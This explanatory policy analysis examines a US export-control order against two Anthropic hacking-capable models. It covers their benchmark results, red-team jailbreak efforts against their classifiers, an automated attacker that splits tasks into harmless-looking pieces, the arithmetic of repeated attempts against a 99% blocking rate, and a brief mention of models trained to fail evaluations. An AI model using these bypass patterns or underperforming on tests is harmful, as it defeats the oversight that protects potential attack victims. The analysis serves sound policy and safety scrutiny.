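A case under section 4817 depends mainly on the first two questions, because that section is about the technology itself. Under section 744.22(b), a poor answer to any of the four questions weakens the case. For example, even a very dangerous model creates little risk of diversion if no hostile service can reach it.

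Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, but the case for restricting each one needs its own evidence. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards for Mythos 5's users, so the case for restricting that model depends on whether one of its selected partners might leak access. The case for restricting Fable 5 depends mostly on its safeguards. Amazon's jailbreak was evidence only about Fable 5, because Mythos 5's users did not need a jailbreak.

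### What the models can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began testing this family of models in April, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the first Glasswing members. In "capture the flag" tasks, a model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

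UK AISI also tested models on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

UK AISI then received a newer version of the same model. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that the earlier version had failed to complete. An evidence file therefore has to specify which model version the testers used.

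For Mythos 5, most of the published figures come from the developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and risks of the two models released with it on June 9, describes four main hacking tests, all run with safeguards off. One of them, ExploitBench, covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must write an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. Automated checks count how many of 16 milestones the model reaches, from causing a crash to running arbitrary code.

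In the Firefox test, the model starts from known crashes in that browser and has to produce a working exploit. In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find a flaw by itself in one of about 830 places in open-source software and then start to exploit it. In CyberGym, the model gets a description of a known flaw and has to trigger that flaw.

| Test | Measure | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
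| ExploitBench | Average share of milestones reached | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| Firefox | Trials that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model could at least write to the program's memory | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced on the first try | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |

Mythos 5 outperforms Opus 4.8 by a wide margin in the Firefox test and by a small one in CyberGym. The Firefox result is less alarming than it looks because Anthropic ran the test without the browser's sandbox, which normally keeps a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. A real attacker would also have to get past the sandbox.

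The research group Epoch AI found a similar split when it reviewed the public evidence, mostly on Mythos Preview, the day before the June order. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a major advance in exploit writing, which most of the benchmarks measure, and expected the same of Mythos 5.

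Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding vulnerabilities. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered Glasswing members up to $100 million in credits to search for them, so some of the increase may come from more searching rather than a better model. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage here is probably that it raises fewer false alarms than its predecessors and is better at identifying which vulnerabilities are serious.

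The Mythos models' lead is least certain in finding vulnerabilities. This matters for the June order because the report by Amazon's researchers mostly showed Fable 5 finding vulnerabilities, with one example of an exploit.

UK AISI also tested early versions of Mythos 5, and Anthropic published the institute's conclusions in the system card. The model performed much like Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts but did not finish Cooling Tower or a new range called Doing Life, which adds basic defences such as antivirus software. On Doing Life, it reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model. UK AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside. None of the ranges had human defenders, and nothing happened when the model set off an alarm, so the results do not show whether it could break into a well-run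 bank or defence ministry.

CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, does not appear to have published a report on either Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The nearest public equivalent is UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a Chinese model. For comparison, it reports that on average the most capable US models, with their safeguards disabled, reached step 28.5 of 32 in The Last Ones and could run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks.

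### How much does a model add for an expert?

A military hacking unit already has experts and tools, so the question is what Mythos 5 would let it do that it could not do before, or could do only slowly. None of these tests measures this directly, because in all of them the model works alone. A direct test would give two groups of experienced hackers the same targets, let only one group use the model, and compare the results.

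Epoch AI collected some indirect evidence from Glasswing members. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that models including Mythos Preview had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing, or authorised hacking, in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. These reports are partners' impressions rather than controlled comparisons.

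UK AISI's tests give a rough idea of the labour a model could save. In February, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would take, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview exceeded that trend. It succeeded in every attempt at all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, so the test had become too easy to show the model's limits. Six tasks is a small sample, and for some of them UK AISI relied on estimates of the human completion time.

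Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk. Models in that tier give meaningful help with known techniques but still need people to complete large operations. A model in the upper tier could run entire operations without people and invent new methods. A lower-tier model can still be a concern for export controls, because a foreign intelligence service can supply the people it needs.

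A beginner would probably gain more from Mythos 5 than the elite hackers of Russia's GRU would, and section 744.22 covers organisations like the GRU. But such an organisation has few elite hackers and could run many copies of a model at once, so even a model no better than its best hackers might let it attack far more targets.

On this evidence, officials had good reason to take the underlying model seriously. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy think tank IAPS, had already urged policymakers to treat Mythos and the wider trend in AI hacking ability as an urgent national security risk. But the order also covered Fable 5, whose users were not supposed to have access to these hacking abilities.

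### Did Fable 5's safeguards work?

Anthropic screens Fable 5's traffic for hacking in two stages. A small detector examines the model's internal activity during every conversation. If it finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block it.

Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Fable 5 with its safeguards on. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but on average only after 27 turns, so the model could do some work before they intervened. The test also involved no deception. Anthropic used red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to find out whether the safeguards could withstand someone trying to get around them.

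The testers looked for both universal jailbreaks and jailbreaks that unlock only a particular task. Anthropic chose tasks that older models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than the task's difficulty.

In a public competition, participants made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks for particular tasks and no universal one. A private competition drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. But participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. The public competition also used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards rather than Fable 5.

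Anthropic's own automated attacker had fewer of these limitations. It could rewind, start again and break a task into harmless-looking pieces over as many as 400 turns. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, both with their normal safeguards.

Some outside experts had more success in getting past the safeguards. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, used custom software to get Opus 4.8, with safeguards like Fable 5's, to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It needed five days to adapt this method to the released version of the safeguards. UK AISI tested the final safeguards and within a few hours had a jailbreak that got the model to answer individual questions about offensive hacking. About two days later, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete one. UK AISI was still improving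 the method when Anthropic released the model.

After the June order, Anthropic correctly emphasised that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. But UK AISI's progress was a warning that skilled attackers with more time might have got further. UK AISI cautioned that these were interim results from a short test, and that the time it took did not measure how strong the safeguards were compared with other models' safeguards.

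Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage an attacker could do before Anthropic repaired the safeguards.

### How serious was Amazon's jailbreak?

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this extra blocking a safety margin. It believes that Amazon's technique got requests within this margin past the classifiers, but nothing dangerous. On this account, the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart from weaker models.

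In June the industry had no agreed way to check such a judgement. Anthropic proposed one on June 30, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

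By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. The second is hard to judge because the public record does not show how many other programs or tasks Amazon's researchers tried. The last two may be less favourable to Anthropic. Its description of the technique suggests that using it took little skill, and Jassy reported the finding to Bessent only two days after the release. A jailbreak that is easy to find is a minor problem if it gives users almost nothing new, but that ease would matter a great deal if the jailbreak enabled a serious attack.

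Anthropic's later decisions are consistent with its view that the behaviour was minor. It gave Opus 5, a general-purpose model, the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it let Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code. It then did the same with Fable 5.1, whose underlying abilities match or exceed those of Mythos 5. These decisions show what Anthropic considered safe, but not whether the government agreed.

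### What does a 99% blocking rate prove?

The classifier that Anthropic trained during the shutdown blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. This is a large improvement if an attacker gets one try, but a much smaller one if they get hundreds.

Suppose that 1% of attempts get past the classifier and that attempts are independent. The chance that the classifier stops *n* attempts in a row is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For 100 attempts, that is about 63%.

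| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if the classifier blocks 99% | If it blocks 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |

Real attempts are not independent. If a classifier rejects the same request every time, repeating it achieves nothing, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can improve his chances. Anthropic can also watch for repeated attempts and close the account, though this is less effective against someone with many accounts.

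A success in this calculation also may not lead to a successful cyberattack. Anthropic says that when its classifier misses the technique, the model's answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Many attacks also require several forbidden answers. Suppose an attack requires five, and the classifier blocks each request 99% of the time. If the attacker tries once for each answer, the chance of getting all five is one in ten billion. With 100 independent tries for each, the chance is about 10%. Limiting retries can therefore matter as much as improving the classifier.

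The figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. An untried method, or a small change to the reported one, might produce a different rate with Fable 5. Anthropic did not publish how many attempts the figure is based on. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 independent attempts with no failures.

CAISI's assessment may be the more useful evidence for the government. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This matters because the original safeguards were in place when Lutnick sent his letter. But Anthropic benefits from the assessment it is reporting, and CAISI does not appear to have published its methods or results. The assessment also doesn't settle the legal question, since even the best safeguards in the industry could leave a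 risk that officials consider unacceptable.

### Is there evidence of a route to foreign military intelligence?

The public evidence is weakest on who has access to the model. Neither the benchmarks nor the safeguard tests show that a military-intelligence organisation in China, Russia or another listed country had an account or was about to get one.

The claim that a China-linked group had used Mythos would help fill this gap, but it rests on one unnamed source. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* also relays a concern that the group might reverse-engineer or distil the model. Fable 5 had classifiers to detect distillation, according to the system card, but it is not clear whether the version of Mythos the group allegedly used had them too.

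Commerce could have looked for better evidence in customers' Fable 5 data, which Anthropic required them to let it keep for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. On June 12, the model had been public for only three days, so all that data should still have existed. Investigators could have searched it for the technique in Amazon's report and checked whether any of the accounts using it had links to a listed country. If several did, that would have supported the order far better than another benchmark score. Finding none would have weakened the case for an immediate worldwide restriction, although a careful intelligence service might have hidden its identity.

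### What had the government seen?

Kessler testified in July that "the US government makes its own independent assessments of the risks of frontier models", as S&P Global reported, and pointed to CAISI. Anthropic, however, said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

These statements are consistent, because Kessler described what the government had concluded and Anthropic described what officials had shown it. The government also had evidence beyond Amazon's report, since it had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the release.

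Kessler did not identify a particular assessment or say when CAISI had completed it. If CAISI had already concluded by June 12 that the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the order must have depended on something else, such as the abilities of the underlying model, intelligence about foreign access, or a different reading of Amazon's findings by the NSA. If CAISI reached its conclusion only afterwards, Commerce may have acted before its own experts had finished examining the safeguards. An emergency could justify that, but "our evaluation of the risks" would then be a less substantial basis for the order than it sounds.

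Kessler also called the order a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing the most advanced models, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). When asked whether the administration would publish rules for the whole industry, he answered, "I think that's going to happen." His answer suggests that Commerce had no settled public standard to apply in June.

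The public can examine the models' benchmark scores, the results of pre-release safeguard tests, and Anthropic's description of the jailbreak, but not Amazon's report, CAISI's tests, the NSA's analysis, or any intelligence about who was trying to get access. Some of this should stay secret, because a detailed jailbreak report could help attackers and evidence about a foreign spy's account might reveal how American agencies found it.

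But the government can publish a good deal without those details. CAISI and UK AISI released their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model came out. It included scores, test conditions and limitations, but no instructions for an attack. Commerce could have released a similar summary for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and given Anthropic a fuller version in confidence.

In their June 18 letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the House members also asked about the "evidentiary thresholds" behind the decision and the criteria for lifting the order. On August 3, five senators asked in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026) how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable vulnerability, and both from a capability that creates an unacceptable risk. They also wanted companies to be able to submit technical evidence and seek reconsideration.

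Such an opportunity would have been useful in June. Anthropic could test Amazon's technique on other models because it had obtained a report it believed was the basis for the order. If the government's real concern was in a classified file, the company was responding to the wrong evidence.

### The classified benchmarks

The administration was already working on a more systematic way to measure hacking ability. The June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence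 officials.

Under the order, agencies are to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to see its own results. Developers can choose whether to give the government early access to a model. But Breaking Defense (2026) points out that they cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the order requires the agency to assess AI models' hacking abilities regardless.

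CAISI has no named role in the process, although it had been testing models since the Biden administration, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The order requires the other agencies only to consult Commerce through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House was working on the order. By the time Kessler cited CAISI's work in July, the president had given the NSA the central decision about dangerous models.

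The agencies had until August 1, seven weeks after the June order, to finish. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official said they met the deadline and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework for working with developers is unclassified but unpublished. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish the framework and that the companies that attended a White House meeting had agreed to the arrangement.

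Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to fail the exact tasks while leaving its other hacking abilities intact. It may also hide which weaknesses worry the government most. These reasons apply less strongly to the threshold, which could describe a general ability, such as taking over a defended company network without human help, without revealing the test questions. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* argues that the secrecy damages public trust because people outside the government cannot learn who evaluates the models, on what terms, or what the evaluators conclude.

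If the NSA designated a model as covered, that alone would not justify an export restriction. The executive order does not authorise mandatory licensing, although it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. BIS could use a classified score as evidence of what a model can do, but under section 744.22(b) it would still need to find a risk that the model would reach foreign military intelligence. Under section 4817, the score could help the departments decide whether the technology is essential to national security.

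Sources briefed on White House meetings told Axios in early August that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art". The term is also a poor measure of danger because it compares a model with its rivals. A year later, a model could pose the same risk but no longer qualify because newer models had overtaken it.

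The definition still caused confusion in September. One person described it to Axios as the government telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model.

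## Does it matter if other models can do the same?

In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 mainly by arguing that the jailbreak gave people no ability they could not get from other models. If so, cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from a foreign military. ECRA gives this argument some support, because Congress told officials to consider what foreigners can obtain elsewhere. But the statute allows some controls even when a substitute exists. Much depends on how good the substitute is, who makes it and whether anyone can withdraw it.

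### What the law says about substitutes

Lawyers use the term "foreign availability" when comparable items exist outside the reach of US controls. Section 4817, one of the two provisions Lutnick cited, contains the firmest rule on it. When agencies identify an emerging technology, the U.S. Code requires them to "take into account" its development abroad, the effect of controls on its development in the US, and how well controls would limit its spread. After weighing these factors, the agencies can still choose to control the technology. Commerce does not appear to have published an analysis of these factors for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

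Section 744.22 of the EAR, the other provision Lutnick relied on, does not mention substitutes. Substitutes are still relevant to whether a risk is "unacceptable", because the GRU gains less from Fable 5 if it can already download a similar model.

Section 4813 of the U.S. Code requires Commerce to have a process for assessing whether a foreign item is "comparable in quality" to a controlled one and available in large enough quantities to make the control "ineffective". The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity". The section does not require Commerce to carry out an assessment before each new control, or to lift a control found to be ineffective.

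ECRA's policy statement is less strict. It describes unilateral US controls as "generally" less effective when buyers can easily get the same items from abroad, and it provides that the government "should" limit such controls to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests. Lutnick could answer that he was protecting such an interest. The statement is stricter about American competitiveness, because officials "must" continually evaluate how controls affect it and apply that evaluation when they impose controls.

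All of this concerns foreign items. A rival American model does not count, however good it is.

### Did other models reproduce the jailbreak results?

On June 12, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It later tried the tasks in Amazon's report on other models and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested at least eight models, and all of them, down to the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the report's one demonstration of an exploit.

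Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its announcement did not include the prompts or the number of attempts each model needed. A model that finds a flaw once in 50 tries is much less useful than one that finds it every time. But Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, agreed that other models could find the same bugs. In an interview reposted in Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*, she added that models without Fable 5's safeguards often "don't need a bypass", because they do not refuse the request.

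Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. By Anthropic's account, then, someone whose request was blocked might have found the same vulnerabilities with Opus 4.8, if that model's safeguards allowed it.

The tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers had not extracted anything special, but weaker evidence about what the next jailbreak might extract, because the model behind Fable 5's safeguards is stronger than the ones Anthropic compared it with. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results for several American models with their system-level safeguards off. Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, captured 57% of the flags in the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8. On a set of difficult capture-the-flag problems, however, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos Preview 66%, a difference that could be due to chance.

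Commerce could have sent OpenAI the same kind of letter it sent Anthropic, so the existence of GPT-5.5 did not make a control futile. But the order looks inconsistent, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stayed available to foreign users throughout the shutdown. If the behaviour in Amazon's report was dangerous, an order limited to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 left most of the danger in place. Otherwise, the government needed a different reason for the order, such as the greater ability of the underlying model.

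### The security experts' letter

The open letter of June 14 made a broader claim than Anthropic's tests support. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the group that wrote to Lutnick and Cairncross. Reuters reported, in a story in the Miami Herald, that the letter had more than 80 signatories, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe. SC Media reported more than 100.

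The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They argued that the jailbreak only allowed secure code review, which means checking software for flaws so that someone can fix them, and that this should not count as an offensive ability. They listed GPT-5.5, Kimi, and Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models as alternatives.

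The signatories defend large companies for a living, and their view of what counts as routine work deserves respect. But attackers can also use a list of unfixed flaws, and the exploit demonstration went a step beyond review. The description "not uniquely good" is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own statement that Mythos 5 is more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. CAISI's figures for Mythos Preview support the signatories more on capture-the-flag problems than on writing exploits.

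### Closed foreign models

A foreign company that hosts a model on its own servers can close accounts or withdraw the model, but Commerce has much less power to make it do so. The US would usually need another government's help. ECRA's policy statement favours such cooperation, describing controls shared by several countries as the "most effective" kind.

There is little evidence about closed foreign models at the frontier, partly because leading Chinese developers often publish their models' weights soon after release. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI tested it between those dates. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top US models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 did not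 reach arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks. But it completed The Last Ones, a simulated corporate attack, in one of ten attempts.

In July, then, a Chinese intelligence service that had Kimi K3 but not Mythos 5 was missing something of real value.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight substitutes are the hardest for export controls to address, because nobody can recall the models or stop users from removing their safeguards.

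According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic's shutdown and promoted it as a model with borderless access. CAISI dates the open-weight release to June 16, so Z.ai may have announced the model before releasing the weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser do not think the timing was a coincidence. Z.ai may well have adjusted its marketing in response to the shutdown, but it could not have trained the model in a day.

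CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. Opus 4.6 was among the models that reproduced the exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests, so GLM-5.2 could probably have done so too. GLM-5.2 also refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-development tasks. Foreign availability is therefore a strong argument for the behaviour in Amazon's report, but it was a much weaker one for the full abilities of Mythos 5 in June, when GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench.

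Researchers measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the earlier closed model that a new open-weight model matches and counting the time between the two releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, reports a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks.

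| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Kind of test | Gap at release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months | UK AISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | General ability | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | Fable 5 | General ability | 175 days | Raschka |

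Figures for general ability can be misleading in a dispute about hacking. Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind on general ability, but it did less than half as well as the top US models on ExploitBench. Estimates of the gap also depend on the method used. CAISI's own measure of overall ability put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

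By December an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had caught up with Mythos 5 in at least one important respect. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. On one of them, Kimi completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Neither model finished the hardest network. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi refused nothing and that each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

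Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, and the comparison does not cover browser exploits, where Anthropic's lead had been largest. Still, Moonshot published these weights on November 4, 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

### What is a lead of five months worth?

A lead of five months can be worth protecting. Suppose Mythos 5 can turn a flaw in a bank's software into full control of its servers, while the best model a hostile service can download can only make the software crash. If the bank gets Mythos 5 first, it has five months to find and repair the flaw. UK AISI similarly describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. The control still has a purpose even though the weaker model is available, because the bank needs time to prevent a takeover.

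The lead may also grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says it could reach nine months because of pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

But the time is useful only if defenders have the model. The June order led Anthropic to shut off both models for everyone, so American companies and foreign intelligence services alike lost access. More than 100 US institutions could use Mythos 5 again from June 26, but by then two weeks of the lead had passed, and the order did not slow Moonshot's work. A control that cut off suspicious accounts and kept trusted defenders connected would have used the lead much better.

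The benefit is also temporary. By December, a licence requirement for Mythos 5 would have done little to keep foreign hackers from attacking the kind of network UK AISI simulated, because they could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Commerce would need to review such a control as substitutes improved, and perhaps move it to newer models, but Lutnick's order set no review date.

### The cost to American developers

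The remaining factor in section 4817 is the effect on development in the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the shutdown pushed foreign governments and businesses towards Chinese open-weight models by showing them that they could lose access to American AI overnight. Japan's Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended that customers use open-weight models to "control their fate".

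They also point to OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth cannot be a reaction to an order issued in June, and Chinese models are also cheaper. UK AISI estimated that a long attack simulation cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The figures show that customers have alternatives, but not how many switched because of the order.

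Graylin and Rosenwasser think the same thing happened with chips, where three years of tightening controls pushed China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry while the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed. They may be right, but the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to restrict software that foreigners could increasingly get elsewhere. In the early 1990s the State Department classed strong encryption as a munition and required a license to export it. Only weak versions, typically with 40-bit secret keys, were easy to export. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. In 1995 a French student broke a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using spare computer time at several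 institutions.

In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded that the controls had delayed the spread of strong encryption around the world. The delay let American intelligence agencies read more foreign communications for longer. The committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually but not abolishing them.

President Clinton moved export controls on commercial encryption to the Commerce Department that November. In the executive order, he found that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad, and that public disclosure or judicial review of the facts about availability would expose classified information. Commerce could make a similar argument about AI models, although ECRA now requires officials to consider development abroad when they use section 4817.

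The policy became harder to sustain as substitutes improved. A 1999 survey led by George Washington University researchers found 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, including at least 167 that used strong encryption. American companies were losing sales to these products, online shops needed secure payments, and privacy groups were fighting the rules in Congress and the courts. In January 2000 Commerce allowed exports of retail encryption products of any key length to most countries after a technical review.

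The controls also weakened security at home. Many companies sold one weak version everywhere to avoid maintaining two, much as Anthropic cut off all its users because it could not sort them by nationality. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, which let attackers break connections that users thought were secure.

Encryption was easier to copy than a frontier model is. A good programmer could write a strong encryption program from published mathematics, whereas training a rival to Mythos 5 takes a large company and many chips. That difference favours controls on AI, but the timing counts against them. Officials got most of a decade of use from the encryption controls, while Moonshot needed about five months to publish a model that matched Mythos 5 on UK AISI's networks.

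## Can the order be challenged in court?

ECRA removes the usual grounds for suing a federal agency. A challenger can still argue that Commerce plainly exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but the first argument rarely succeeds. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the June order but dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the order, so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

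### What section 4821 takes away

Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary, lacks evidence or breaks the law. But 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts the Commerce Department's actions under the export control provisions of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) from the APA's sections on judicial review.

The main exception is for civil penalties, which Commerce can impose only after a formal hearing. To get that hearing, Anthropic would have had to disobey the order and wait for Commerce to charge it. It could then have argued that the order was invalid. But if it lost, it would have faced a separate penalty for each violation, and its executives might have faced prosecution.

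### How plain must the error be?

Federal courts stopped officials from exceeding their powers long before Congress passed the APA in 1946, and they can still do so where the APA does not apply. Lawyers call a challenge on this ground an *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers") claim. In two July 2022 decisions, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia explained that such a claim can achieve little under ECRA.

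FedEx brought the first case, *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (D.C. Circuit, 2022). BIS had accused it of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment to restricted organisations in France and Pakistan without licences. FedEx settled for $500,000, then sued, arguing that Commerce could not punish a carrier for helping with an unlawful export it did not know about. It asked for a standard of review that was easier to meet, because Congress had withdrawn only APA review, not all judicial review. The court refused and ruled against FedEx, requiring proof that the agency had "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand".

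Eleven days later, the D.C. Circuit applied this standard to the Entity List in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had listed Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China, for allegedly using forced labour, which the company disputed. Changji pointed out that the section of ECRA on the list mentions threats such as weapons and terrorism, but not human rights. The court answered that section 4813(a)(16) lets the Secretary take "any other action" necessary to carry out the Act, unless the law prohibits it. Protecting human rights is one of ECRA's stated purposes, and the court found nothing in the Act that forbids listing a company for that reason.

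The court described an ultra vires claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a last resort that is unlikely to succeed. The Supreme Court repeated the comparison in a 2025 case about storing nuclear waste.

### How would objections to the June order fare?

Some of the best objections to the June order would do badly under this standard because they rest on Commerce's regulations. The limit to "specific" exports is in section 744.22 of the EAR, and the definition of "release" is in part 734. In Changji's case, the D.C. Circuit doubted that anyone can use an ultra vires claim to enforce an agency's own regulations, so a judge could agree that Commerce had misread both provisions and still let the order stand. A challenger could instead rely on the statute's definition of an export, but that definition only lists what the term "includes", which gives Commerce room to argue that it covers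 more.

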